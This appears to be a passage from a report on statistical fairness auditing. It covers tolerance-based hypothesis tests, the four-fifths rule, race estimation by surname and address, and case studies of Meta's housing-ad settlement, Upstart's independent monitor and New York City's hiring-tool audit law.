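An auditor may want to know whether there is any gap, whether it is larger than the tolerance, or whether it is within the tolerance. Each question needs its own test. A test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim the auditor rejects only if the data strongly contradict it.

| Question | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if the data contradict it |
|---|---|---|
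| Is there any gap? | The gap is zero | The selection rates differ |
| Is the gap larger than the tolerance? | The gap is at most ε | The decision-maker exceeds the tolerance |
| Is the gap within the tolerance? | The gap is at least ε | The decision-maker meets the tolerance |

All three tests use the standard error, which measures how much the gap typically varies from one sample to another. Each group's selection rate, $p_1$ or $p_2$, has a sampling variance, $V_1$ or $V_2$, that shrinks as the group gets larger. The standard error of the gap is the square root of their sum. With $n_i$ people in group $i$,

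$$V_i = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{V_1 + V_2}$$

The measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. In large samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true gap.

Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, a difference of 10 points, and the tolerance is 5 points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.0024 + 0.0025) = 0.07, or 7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 24 points. Because this interval includes values both below and above 5, the sample is too small to tell whether the tolerance is exceeded. With 10,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the standard error is 0.7 points and the interval runs from 8.6 to 11.4 points, which is entirely above the tolerance.

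| People per group | Selection rates | 95% interval | Any gap? | Above 5 points? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60%, 50% | −4 to 24 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 400 | 60%, 50% | 3 to 17 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 60%, 50% | 8.6 to 11.4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 60%, 58% | 0.6 to 3.4 | Yes | No | Yes |

An auditor can also calculate a test statistic for the tolerance directly. Kamiran and Calders give the formula for a gap of any set size $d_0$:

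$$\frac{(p_1 - p_2) - d_0}{SE}$$

With 100 people per group and $d_0$ equal to the 5-point tolerance, the test statistic is 5/7, or about 0.7. This is too low to conclude that the tolerance is exceeded, because a one-sided test with a 5% risk of wrongly reaching that conclusion requires at least 1.64. With 10,000 people per group, the statistic is 7.1, which is high enough.

An auditor who has every decision an employer made last year knows the gap for that year exactly. The interval is still useful for judging how the employer's procedure would treat other applicants of the same kind. Auditors usually want to know this about a classifier, because it will go on making decisions.

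### Proving that a gap is acceptable

Many audits test only whether there is any gap and treat a non-significant result as a pass. This makes it easier to pass with a small sample. For example, the employer with 100 men and 100 women would pass with a measured gap of 10 points. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) instead proposes equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that two versions of a medicine have the same effect. The null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, so the firm has to show that it complies.

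The auditor calculates a 90% interval, which corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly passing a firm. The firm passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information", and the auditor collects more data. Huang and Hooker want the auditor to fix the tolerance, the test and the sample size before seeing any results, because an auditor who chooses them afterwards can usually find a combination that gives the desired verdict.

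The closer a firm's true gap in selection rates is to the tolerance, the larger the sample it needs to show that it complies. By the sample-size formula, a firm with selection rates of 50% and 47% needs about 7,700 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that its gap is below a 5-point tolerance. With rates of 50% and 46%, it needs about 31,000. Halving the distance to the tolerance quadruples the required sample, so a firm that adjusts its classifier until the gap is just under the tolerance will find it very hard to prove that it complies.

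Huang and Hooker applied their method to car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with no accidents, in 923 ZIP codes. All 34 companies failed the test, with prices $34 to $158 a year higher in ZIP codes where most residents were not white than in white ones of comparable risk. Insurers had objected to the measure of risk, an average of claims costs across companies, because it may not match each company's own costs.

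The study also found that such audits often miscalculate standard errors. Auditors often fit a regression, a formula that predicts the price from risk and ethnicity, using software that calculates standard errors as if prices varied randomly around the formula. But a pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same driver. In the Illinois data, the usual standard errors were wrong by a factor of up to 2.6, some too large and some too small. The formula for two selection rates avoids this problem because it only accounts for chance in who is sampled.

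### Why a fixed ratio fails in small samples

The four-fifths rule does not account for the number of applicants. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) gives the example of selection rates of 67% for Black applicants and 90% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.74. With 100 applicants in each group, chance would hardly ever produce such a gap. But an employer who selects seven of ten Black applicants and nine of ten white applicants, a difference of only two people, also fails the rule, with a ratio of 0.78.

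The four-fifths rule often gives false alarms, even in samples that seem reasonably large. If an employer selects 20% of each of two groups in the long run, and each group has 100 applicants, the lower observed rate will be less than four fifths of the higher one about 43% of the time. With 2,000 applicants in each group, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time. The rule also misses real gaps. If the true rates are 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.7, samples of 50 people per group will still pass about 30% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, published soon after the federal agencies adopted the rule, also found that both kinds of error are frequent.

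Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers who select in two stages. Minority and majority applicants came from identical populations, so every alarm was false. With 200 applicants, 24 of them (12%) from the minority, the rule gave a false alarm 10% to 35% of the time when the employer passed 10% or 30% of applicants. If an employer with such a pool hires 18 of the 176 majority applicants, hiring two of the 24 minority applicants gives a ratio of selection rates of 0.81, which passes the rule, while hiring one gives 0.41, which fails it.

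Roth and colleagues found far fewer false alarms when they also required a statistically significant gap. When they then simulated realistic differences in scores between ethnic groups, an employer who used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview fell below four fifths about 75% of the time. These alarms reflected real differences in scores.

In small samples, adding a significance test removes many correct alarms as well as false ones. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several such tests and found them of limited value because they have low power, meaning that they usually miss real gaps. None of these methods can establish from one year's figures whether an employer with 20 applicants a year exceeds the tolerance. Combining several years helps if the employer's procedure has stayed the same.

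### Why significance alone fails in large samples

US courts often use a different rule of thumb. They compare the number of people selected from a group with the number expected if selection were random, and measure the shortfall in standard deviations. According to an EEOC letter, courts more often find adverse impact if the shortfall is more than two or three standard deviations.

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, the employer selected 110 people, so random selection would have included 55 women on average. The shortfall of five women is 1.4 standard deviations. With 10,000 people per group and the same selection rates, the shortfall would be 500 women, or 14 standard deviations, although the gap between the rates is still 10 percentage points. A larger number of standard deviations makes chance a less plausible explanation, but the number grows with the sample even if the gap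 stays the same.

A lender with a million applicants in each group could therefore fail this test by approving 50.0% of one group and 49.8% of the other, a gap of 2.8 standard deviations. With rates near 50%, the smallest gap that exceeds two standard deviations is about 14 points for groups of 100, 1.4 points for groups of 10,000 and 0.14 points for groups of a million. An auditor who relies on significance alone in effect applies a stricter tolerance as the number of applicants grows.

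Lawyers and statisticians say a gap has "practical significance" if it is large enough to matter. US appeals courts disagree about whether a small but statistically significant gap can support a claim. In a case about Amtrak, which promoted union members to management only after a year in their current job, the trial court dismissed the claim because it found the evidence neither statistically nor practically significant. The appeals court reversed but said it was a close call. Testing against a tolerance separates practical from statistical significance, because the tolerance defines which gaps matter and the standard error measures the uncertainty in the estimated gap.

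### Certifying a violation

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish two reasons for testing. An auditor who formally certifies a violation wants to avoid false accusations, while one who screens for early signs of trouble would accept more false alarms to miss fewer violations.

For certification, the null hypothesis is that the gap is between 0 and ε, with the disadvantaged group named in advance. The authors measure the evidence with empirical likelihood. This method starts by giving everyone in the sample the same weight and then finds the smallest change in the weights that would produce a proposed gap. The larger the change, the less plausible the proposed gap. If $L(d)$ is the likelihood of a gap $d$, the test statistic is

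$$T = -2\log\frac{\max_{0 \le d \le \varepsilon} L(d)}{\max_{d \ge 0} L(d)}$$

It is zero if the measured gap is within the tolerance and grows as the measured gap rises above it.

The auditor must decide how large $T$ has to be to conclude that the tolerance is exceeded. False accusations are most likely when the true gap is exactly ε, so Tang and colleagues set the limit for that case. In large samples, the measured gap is then below ε half the time, which makes $T$ zero. The other half of the time, $T$ is distributed like the square of a standard normal variable. To keep false accusations at 5%, $T$ must exceed the limit in only a tenth of these nonzero cases, which gives a limit of 2.71, or 1.645 squared. For large samples, this is the same as requiring the measured gap to exceed the tolerance by 1.645 standard errors. If the true gap is smaller than ε, the chance of a false accusation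 falls towards zero as the sample grows.

The test also gives a lower confidence bound, the smallest gap that the data do not rule out. An auditor certifies a violation if this bound is above the tolerance. For selection rates of 60% and 50%, the 95% lower bound is about 8.8 points with 10,000 people per group, so the auditor certifies a violation of a 5-point tolerance. With 400 per group it is 4.2 points, enough to show a gap but not a violation. With 100 per group it is zero. Publishing the bound lets readers apply a different tolerance.

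Empirical likelihood is most useful for numerical outcomes with a skewed distribution, such as prices. In the paper's simulations with small, skewed samples, it detected more violations than a t-test, the standard test for averages. A related paper, *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), extends the approach to tolerances that differ by direction, such as 2 points against women and 5 against men.

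### The Compas results

Tang and colleagues applied their tests to the Compas risk scores for criminal defendants, using 2,174 Black and white defendants who scored at least 5 out of 10. They compared positive predictive values, the share of people labelled high-risk who went on to reoffend, rather than selection rates.

The predictive value was higher for Black defendants, and the 90% lower bound on the difference was 2.51 points. The test therefore shows that the difference exceeds a 1-point tolerance, but not that it exceeds a 3-point one. It also does not show that the difference is within 3 points, which would require an upper bound. The higher value supports a narrow version of the claim by Northpointe, the developer of Compas, that a high-risk label was no less accurate for Black defendants. It does not measure how often each group received the label or how often people who did not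 reoffend received it.

The bound of 2.51 is probably too high. The method treats the reference value, here the predictive value for white defendants, as practically free of sampling error. But this value was estimated from the same data set, so it is uncertain too. The standard error for the difference between two proportions includes the uncertainty of both groups and would give a lower bound. Tang and colleagues present their figure as a stronger result than the 1.87 points certified in an earlier study by Cherian and Candès, but leaving out part of the uncertainty would also produce a larger figure.

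Differences within the groups were larger. The lower bound on the difference between Black men under 25 and white defendants was about 8 points. For white women under 25, the predictive value was at least 15 points below the average for everyone labelled high-risk. White women over 45, one of the other groups with a large shortfall, had only 27 members.

### Screening for a violation

The more sensitive of the paper's two screening tests raises an alert if the measured gap exceeds the tolerance by about 1.4 standard errors, less than the 1.645 needed for certification. It also raises an alert if two random halves of the same group differ significantly from each other, which happens about 5% of the time. Alerts of this second kind are random, because comparing two halves of one group gives no information about its gap with any other group.

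In large samples, this test raises an alarm 12.6% of the time when the true gap equals the tolerance and 5% of the time when the gap is smaller. By the paper's formulas, an ordinary one-sided test with a 12.6% false-alarm rate at the tolerance would detect more violations and raise almost no alarms for gaps well below the tolerance. An auditor who wants an early warning can therefore use the certification test with a laxer limit on false alarms.

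### Many subgroups

Testing many groups is likely to flag some wrongly, even if each test is sound. If 26 separate groups all have a gap exactly equal to the tolerance, and each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one group is 74%.

Tang and colleagues control this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each group, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of evidence at least as strong if the gap only equalled the tolerance. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th smallest with

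$$\frac{k}{K} \times 5\%$$

where $K$ is the number of groups. The auditor then flags every group up to the last one that is below its limit. With 26 groups, a single flagged group needs a p-value below 0.19%. If ten groups have strong evidence against them, the tenth needs only 1.9%. On average, at most 5% of the flags in an audit are then false.

In simulated audits of 1,000 people in 26 groups, each person had a numerical outcome with a standard deviation of 1, and the tolerance was 0.25. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the certification test flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the more sensitive screening test did so in 90%. When half the groups exceeded the tolerance by 0.25, the certification test found 19% of them and the screening test found 58%. On average, 4% of the certification test's flags were false, compared with 16% of the screening test's. With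 about 38 people per group, an auditor cannot keep both false flags and missed violations low.

The paper proves its guarantee only for groups that do not overlap. Men and men under 25 overlap, as do many of the Compas subgroups. The intervals for those subgroups are also not corrected for the number of subgroups, so the most extreme results are better treated as leads to be checked than as findings.

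If nobody knows which group to examine, an auditor can search for the most suspicious one with a scan statistic, which epidemiologists use to find clusters of disease. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) applies it to groups of people who regularly spend time in the same places. In the paper's example, a bank approves 40% of the people who visit a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block, but 60% of everyone else. Because a search through many groups can turn up a large gap by chance, the auditor can repeat it on simulated data in which everyone has the same chance of approval, and see how large a gap appears there.

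*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) proves a lower limit on the number of people that any test of the largest gap requires. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, so even a data set of a million people has fewer than a thousand per combination on average.

### When the auditor has to guess people's group

US lenders must not discriminate by race, but outside mortgages they generally may not ask applicants about it. Regulators have therefore estimated race from names and addresses, as they did in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans that led to a $98 million fine. Meta has estimated race in a similar way. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts with each group's share of the people with a given surname in the census and adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose half the people with a surname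 are Black and half are white. If a neighbourhood is home to three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population, a resident with that surname has a 75% chance of being Black.

An auditor can estimate a gap from these probabilities by assigning everyone to their most likely group, or by counting a person with a 75% chance of being Black as three quarters of a Black applicant and one quarter of a white one. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, show how both methods can misestimate the gap. They imagine a rich neighbourhood with 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and a poor one with the numbers reversed. The auditor knows only where people live.

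If a bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group. Assigning people to their most likely group puts everyone in the rich neighbourhood into the advantaged group and everyone in the poor one into the disadvantaged group, so the measured gap is 100 points instead of 40. The next table adds another example from the same paper and one in which the bank favours the advantaged group by 10 points within each neighbourhood, approving 80% and 70% in the rich one and 30% and 20% in the poor one.

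| The bank's behaviour within each neighbourhood | True gap | Most likely group | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the groups alike | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours the disadvantaged group | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours the advantaged group | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Weighting gives the right answer only if the groups have equal approval rates within each neighbourhood. If the bank discriminates between groups within a neighbourhood, which is the behaviour an auditor wants to find, weighting understates the gap. With a tolerance of 25 points, the bank in the last row would wrongly pass.

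Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications in which applicants had stated their race. They estimated race from location alone. Assigning people to groups overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Leaving out people whose group was uncertain increased the overstatement, and requiring a probability above 90% excluded 63% of the applications.

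The error can be large. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, used North Carolina's voter records, which include self-reported race. The share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of white voters, but weighting by BISG probabilities gave a gap of 24.1 points. Their correction raised the estimate to 48.5. The correction assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, surnames are unrelated to the outcome. This is plausible for many outcomes, but not if an employer rejects people because of their names.

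A larger sample does not help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. Guessing people's race accurately is not enough either. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, linked North Carolina voters to car insurance prices by ZIP code and found that using estimated race could make a disparity look smaller or larger than it was. Misclassification mixes the groups, which pulls their averages together. But the mistakes also depend on an area's make-up and wealth, which are related to prices, and this can push the averages apart. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) estimated income differences between racial groups in US census data without using recorded race. The estimate for one combination of differences was 3.4 points, close to the true figure of 2.8, but the estimates for two others were far off.

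A developer who removes the gap between estimated groups may leave a large gap between the real ones. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that independence from an estimated attribute does not imply independence from the true one. Suppose the bank approves 50 people in each neighbourhood, so the estimated gap is zero by either method. If 42 of the 50 approved in the rich neighbourhood and 20 of the 50 approved in the poor one belong to the advantaged group, the true approval rates are 62% for that group and 38% for the other.

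A similar problem arises when only some people state their group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that such an audit may be unable to establish who benefited and who was harmed. Suppose an employer selects 60% of 450 men, 56% of 450 women, and half of 100 applicants who did not state their sex. If those 100 were 50 men and 50 women, the true gap could be from about 6 points in favour of women to about 14 points in favour of men. An auditor who reports a 4-point gap and passes the employer is assuming that the people who did not answer resemble those who did.

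### Why a gap may not last

A classifier that met the tolerance on past applicants may exceed it on future ones. Fukuchi and Sakuma (2015), in *Fairness-Aware Learning with Restriction of Universal Dependency using f-Divergences*, prove an upper limit on how much greater the dependence can be among new people than in the sample. The part of this limit due to chance shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. The proof covers many measures of dependence but assumes that the new people come from the same population as the sample.

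Developers can also mislead themselves by trying many classifiers. Suppose ten classifiers all have a true gap of 7 points, and a developer tests each on a fresh sample of about 1,200 people per group, which gives a standard error of 2 points. Each classifier has a 16% chance of showing a gap below the 5-point tolerance, so there is an 82% chance that at least one appears to meet it. The developer should test the chosen classifier again on people whose data was not used to choose it.

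A correctly measured gap can still change when the mix of applicants changes. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group. In the other group, it approves 60% of applicants with a long credit history and 45% of those without one. If a fifth of the second group lack a long history, the gap is 3 points. If an advertising campaign raises that share to two fifths, the gap becomes 6 points, although the classifier is the same. Asiaee and Aryan's result on changing base rates is another example.

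Repeatedly testing the gap raises the chance of a false alarm. If the true gap stays exactly at the tolerance, twelve monthly tests with a 5% error rate have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Small changes also take a long time to prove. To have an 80% chance of certifying that a gap of 6 points exceeds a tolerance of 5, a lender needs data on about 30,000 people per group. With 400 applicants a month from each group, it would need more than six years to collect them. Huang and Hooker suggest setting a trigger for a new audit in advance. If the trigger is lower than the tolerance, the lender can investigate a growing gap long before anyone could certify a violation.

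## What happened when tolerances were used in practice?

A court order made Meta narrow the racial gap in who sees housing advertisements, but advertisers paid for the change, and the order covered less than a reader would assume from its headline figures. The lender Upstart let an outside monitor test its model for disparities, but the two could not agree on how much accuracy the company should give up to reduce them. New York City requires employers to publish selection-rate ratios for automated hiring tools but sets no minimum ratio, and few employers have published theirs.

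### Meta and the housing advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Meta's algorithms then decide who in that audience sees the ad. In August 2018, according to the recitals of the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with Meta, a federal housing official filed a complaint about both steps. The government sued in June 2022, alleging that Meta's algorithms used information related to sex and race to predict which ads were relevant to whom, so that the people who saw a housing ad differed systematically from the people the advertiser had wanted to reach.

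Meta denied wrongdoing and settled within a week. The civil penalty was $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. That sum was trivial for Meta. Its promise to build a new system for delivering housing advertisements mattered more, as did the US attorney's warning in the department's announcement that the litigation would resume if Meta failed to show enough change.

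### The distance between two audiences

The settlement compares an advertisement's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who was shown this particular advertisement. The measure is

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

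Here $d_g$ is group $g$'s share of the advertisement's impressions, an impression being one showing to one user. The baseline $e_g$ is the group's share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience received in those 30 days. If men and women each account for half of the baseline but men get only 40% of the showings, the distance is 10%, because a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men to restore the balance. (The settlement calls this quantity "variance", but it is not the variance that statisticians use.)

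Meta calculates one distance for sex, using what people state in their profiles, and one for race, using four categories: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Meta does not record race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas, which introduces errors.

The baseline counts impressions, so someone who spends hours a day on Facebook has more weight in it than someone who visits once a week. The settlement in effect treats time spent on the platform as an explanatory attribute. If the women in an eligible audience see twice as many advertisements as the men, an advertisement that women see twice as often as men do has a distance of zero.

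The Justice Department and Meta negotiated two limits, 10% and 5%. For two groups of equal weight, a distance of 10% allows a 40 to 60 split. The ratio between the groups' chances of being shown the advertisement is then 0.67, which would fail the four-fifths rule. A distance of 5% allows a 45 to 55 split, a ratio of 0.82, which would just pass.

The same limits are much looser for a small minority. If African Americans make up 12% of the baseline, their share of the showings can drop to 2% without the distance exceeding 10%. Their chance of seeing the advertisement would then be about 15% of everyone else's. A group that makes up 10% of the baseline could be excluded entirely within the same limit.

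### A limit for most advertisements

The agreement sets the share of housing advertisements that must meet each limit in each four-month period, so no single advertisement has to meet either one. The court adopted these shares as an order in January 2023. They rose in three stages during that year and then stayed at the final level. The Justice Department announced that, among advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, the final level required a distance of at most 10% in 91.7% of advertisements for sex and 81.0% for estimated race, and a distance of at most 5% in 84.5% and 61.0%, respectively.

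Chance variation is a reason not to demand 100% compliance. If each of 300 impressions were equally likely to go to a man or a woman, the distance would still exceed 5% about 7% of the time. With 1,000 impressions this would almost never happen, so chance does not explain why the agreement lets nearly two in five of the larger advertisements exceed 5% by race. The agreement also does not limit how large the distance may be in the exceptions, so distances of 11% and 60% count as the same failure.

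### How Meta narrows the distance

Meta runs an automatic auction each time it could show a user an advertisement. It scores each competing advertisement by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adding a quality score. Meta normally sets the bid for the advertiser, within a budget.

Meta's new system, the Variance Reduction System, measures the distance at intervals while an advertisement is running and changes the bids. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning (2025)* explains that if men make up a larger share of the actual audience than of the eligible one, the system bids lower for men, higher for women, or both. The algorithm that chooses the adjustment never receives an individual's sex or race. It receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement for each group, and it has learned from past data which adjustments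 tend to reduce the distance. The same work notes that, if the system succeeds, it has the same effect as using sex and race directly.

### What the reviewer found

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results for each period. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department approved it. The table covers housing advertisements with at least 300 impressions. Its figures come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and later reports with the same title, published in October 2023, March 2024 and October 2024. Each cell shows the percentage of advertisements within the limit, followed by the percentage required.

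| Period | Sex, 10% limit | Sex, 5% limit | Race, 10% limit | Race, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Apr 2023 | 87.6 (80.6) | 78.1 (68.5) | 75.6 (69.7) | 52.1 (48.5) |
| May–Aug 2023 | 93.5 (84.8) | 86.7 (73.4) | 80.1 (74.0) | 57.6 (52.6) |
| Sept–Dec 2023 | 93.8 (90.2) | 83.8 (78.3) | 81.3 (80.1) | 58.8 (56.8) |
| May–Aug 2024 | 93.7 (90.2) | 86.3 (78.3) | 83.8 (80.1) | 64.0 (56.8) |

Meta met every target, with the widest margin on sex and the narrowest on race. When the final 10% target for race first applied, Meta met it by only 1.2 points. In the summer of 2024, more than a third of housing advertisements still had a racial distance above 5%, and about one in six had a distance above 10%.

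Guidehouse recalculated the distances from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement and got the same results to the last decimal. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals. Guidehouse had no data on individual users and ran no test advertisements. To check the earlier steps, it invented users with surnames and postal areas, had Meta process them, and compared Meta's output with its own.

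These checks found problems. Meta estimates the eligible audience from a sample that is supposed to contain 6,000 users. In late 2023, a software fault left about a tenth of the samples with less than three quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse estimated how much this could have inflated the results and concluded that Meta would have passed anyway, although its margin was narrowest in that period.

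Privacy protection had a larger effect. Meta adds random noise to its racial totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. When Guidehouse had Meta process the same invented advertisements 30 times, the measured distance for one of them varied between 2.9% and 26.3%, although the deliveries had not changed. The noise lowered the share of invented advertisements within the 5% limit from 54.2% to an average of 32.9%, so it tended to make Meta's results look worse. It also makes a measured racial distance unreliable for any one advertisement, and the targets therefore make sense only for large numbers of them.

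### An outside test

Guidehouse compared Meta's results with the targets, but not with what Meta would have delivered without the system. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, using only the access any advertiser has.

The researchers ran each advertisement twice, labelling one copy as housing, which switches the system on, and leaving the other unlabelled. Real housing advertisements must carry the label, so they used six advertisements for other things: a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Three repetitions, with separate runs for sex and race, produced 36 pairs.

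Without the system, the racial distance was above 10% in all 18 pairs run for race. With it, the distance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The distance for sex needed less correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 unlabelled copies.

The experiment is strong evidence that the system changed the racial mix a great deal, but weaker evidence that it brought the mix close to Meta's baseline. Imana and colleagues could not see that baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the copies that the system had adjusted. Those audiences were bound to be fairly close to their own average.

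For the same budget, the labelled copies reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. The researchers also compared the hair advertisement's audiences group by group. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw the advertisement less when the system was on, and the gap narrowed because views fell more in the group that had seen it more. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down. The settlement does not forbid it, because the targets cover only the groups' shares, not the total number of showings.

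Part of the loss in reach was avoidable. When the researchers split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, they nearly always reached more people in every group than the system did with the full $20. But an equal split of money does not guarantee an equal number of showings, and advertisers could not use this method for housing because, as *Into the Unknown (2026)* notes, platforms do not let US advertisers target housing, job or credit advertisements by demographic group. Meta could split the budget for them, but it would then be openly spending money on people according to their estimated race.

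### What the targets left out

Even if one accepts the 10% limit, the settlement counts showings of advertisements, though it could have counted the people who saw them. If Meta showed an advertisement for a flat once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women would have equal numbers of showings. The distance would then be zero if the baseline were half men and half women, even though 99 more men than women had seen the advertisement.

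The targets also give every advertisement the same weight, however many times it was shown. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 political advertisements from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The rules let 19% of the larger advertisements exceed the 10% racial limit. If those were the biggest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions. Housing advertisements may be distributed differently, and nobody has shown that Meta exempted its biggest customers. But Meta could have done so and still met the targets, and the reviewer was not required to check whether it had.

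The advocacy group Upturn also pointed out that the system does not cover disability or national origin, and does not look at combinations such as race and sex together (Ebadolahi, 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*). An advertisement can therefore meet both limits and still rarely reach Black women.

### After the court's oversight

Austin (2023) reports in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements in the United States in 2023, and announced an extension to housing and employment advertisements in Canada. No court order set targets for these extensions. Imana and colleagues tested the hair advertisement three times under each of the three US labels.

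| Label | Share of showings to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Under the employment and credit labels, the distance stayed above 10%, close to its value when Meta delivered the advertisement with no label. This was a small test of one advertisement. Still, the company, the advertisement and the name of the system were the same in each row, and the distance changed greatly only under the label with legally binding targets.

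The settlement's term ran until 27 June 2026. By then the federal government had turned against disparate impact in general, and there is no sign that it sought an extension. Public reporting had declined long before. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer's reports, the latest from October 2024. Meta had promised to post the reports "on an ongoing basis", but the announcement containing that promise has no update after December 2023.

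*Into the Unknown*, written a month before the term ended, says the system was still in use for housing, employment and credit. Meta appears to have published nothing since June showing whether housing advertisements still meet the old targets. An outsider could find out by repeating the paired test, which costs $40 a pair.

### Upstart and the alternative model

Upstart runs an online platform whose model helps banks decide who gets a personal loan and at what price. The model has used information about applicants' education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay about $3,500 more for a five-year loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. An agreement followed rather than a lawsuit, and in December 2020 Upstart,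 the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor to examine the model. The firm could recommend changes but not order them.

Relman Colfax published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. For loan approvals, it divided each group's approval rate by that of white applicants, using estimates of applicants' race. A disparity called for further work only if the ratio was low enough to matter in practice and the gap was statistically significant. The significance test helps rule out low ratios that arise by chance in small samples, while the ratio threshold excludes gaps that are statistically significant in large samples but too small to matter.

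The approval rate for Black applicants met both conditions. Relman Colfax did not treat that as proof of discrimination, but it did look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that would serve the lender's purpose with a smaller gap. This search would be the last step of a disparate-impact case. The firm's third report, in September 2022, described candidate models that narrowed the gap but were somewhat less accurate.

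According to the final report, the monitor and Upstart could not agree on whether such an alternative predicted defaults well enough to meet the company's business needs. The law gives little guidance, since it refers to alternatives that serve the lender's legitimate needs without stating how many extra defaults a lender must accept.

If two models count as equally good whenever chance could explain the difference in their accuracy, the acceptable loss of accuracy depends on how many loans are in the test. It would be large with few loans and almost zero with millions. The lender can also object that a loss too small to detect in testing still costs money when it is repeated across a whole loan book. Two parties who want to avoid this dispute need a second tolerance, for lost accuracy, set before either knows which models it would rule out.

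### New York City's published ratios

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The summary lists each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, and gives each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

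Many tools give a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. A tool can look much better at the median than at the cut-off an employer uses. For example, if two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart, about 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of all candidates, it invites about 12.2% of the first group and 7.9% of the second, a ratio of 0.64.

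To test compliance for *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit summaries and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The law applies only if a hiring tool largely replaces human judgement or outweighs the other criteria, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no summary therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers.

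The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

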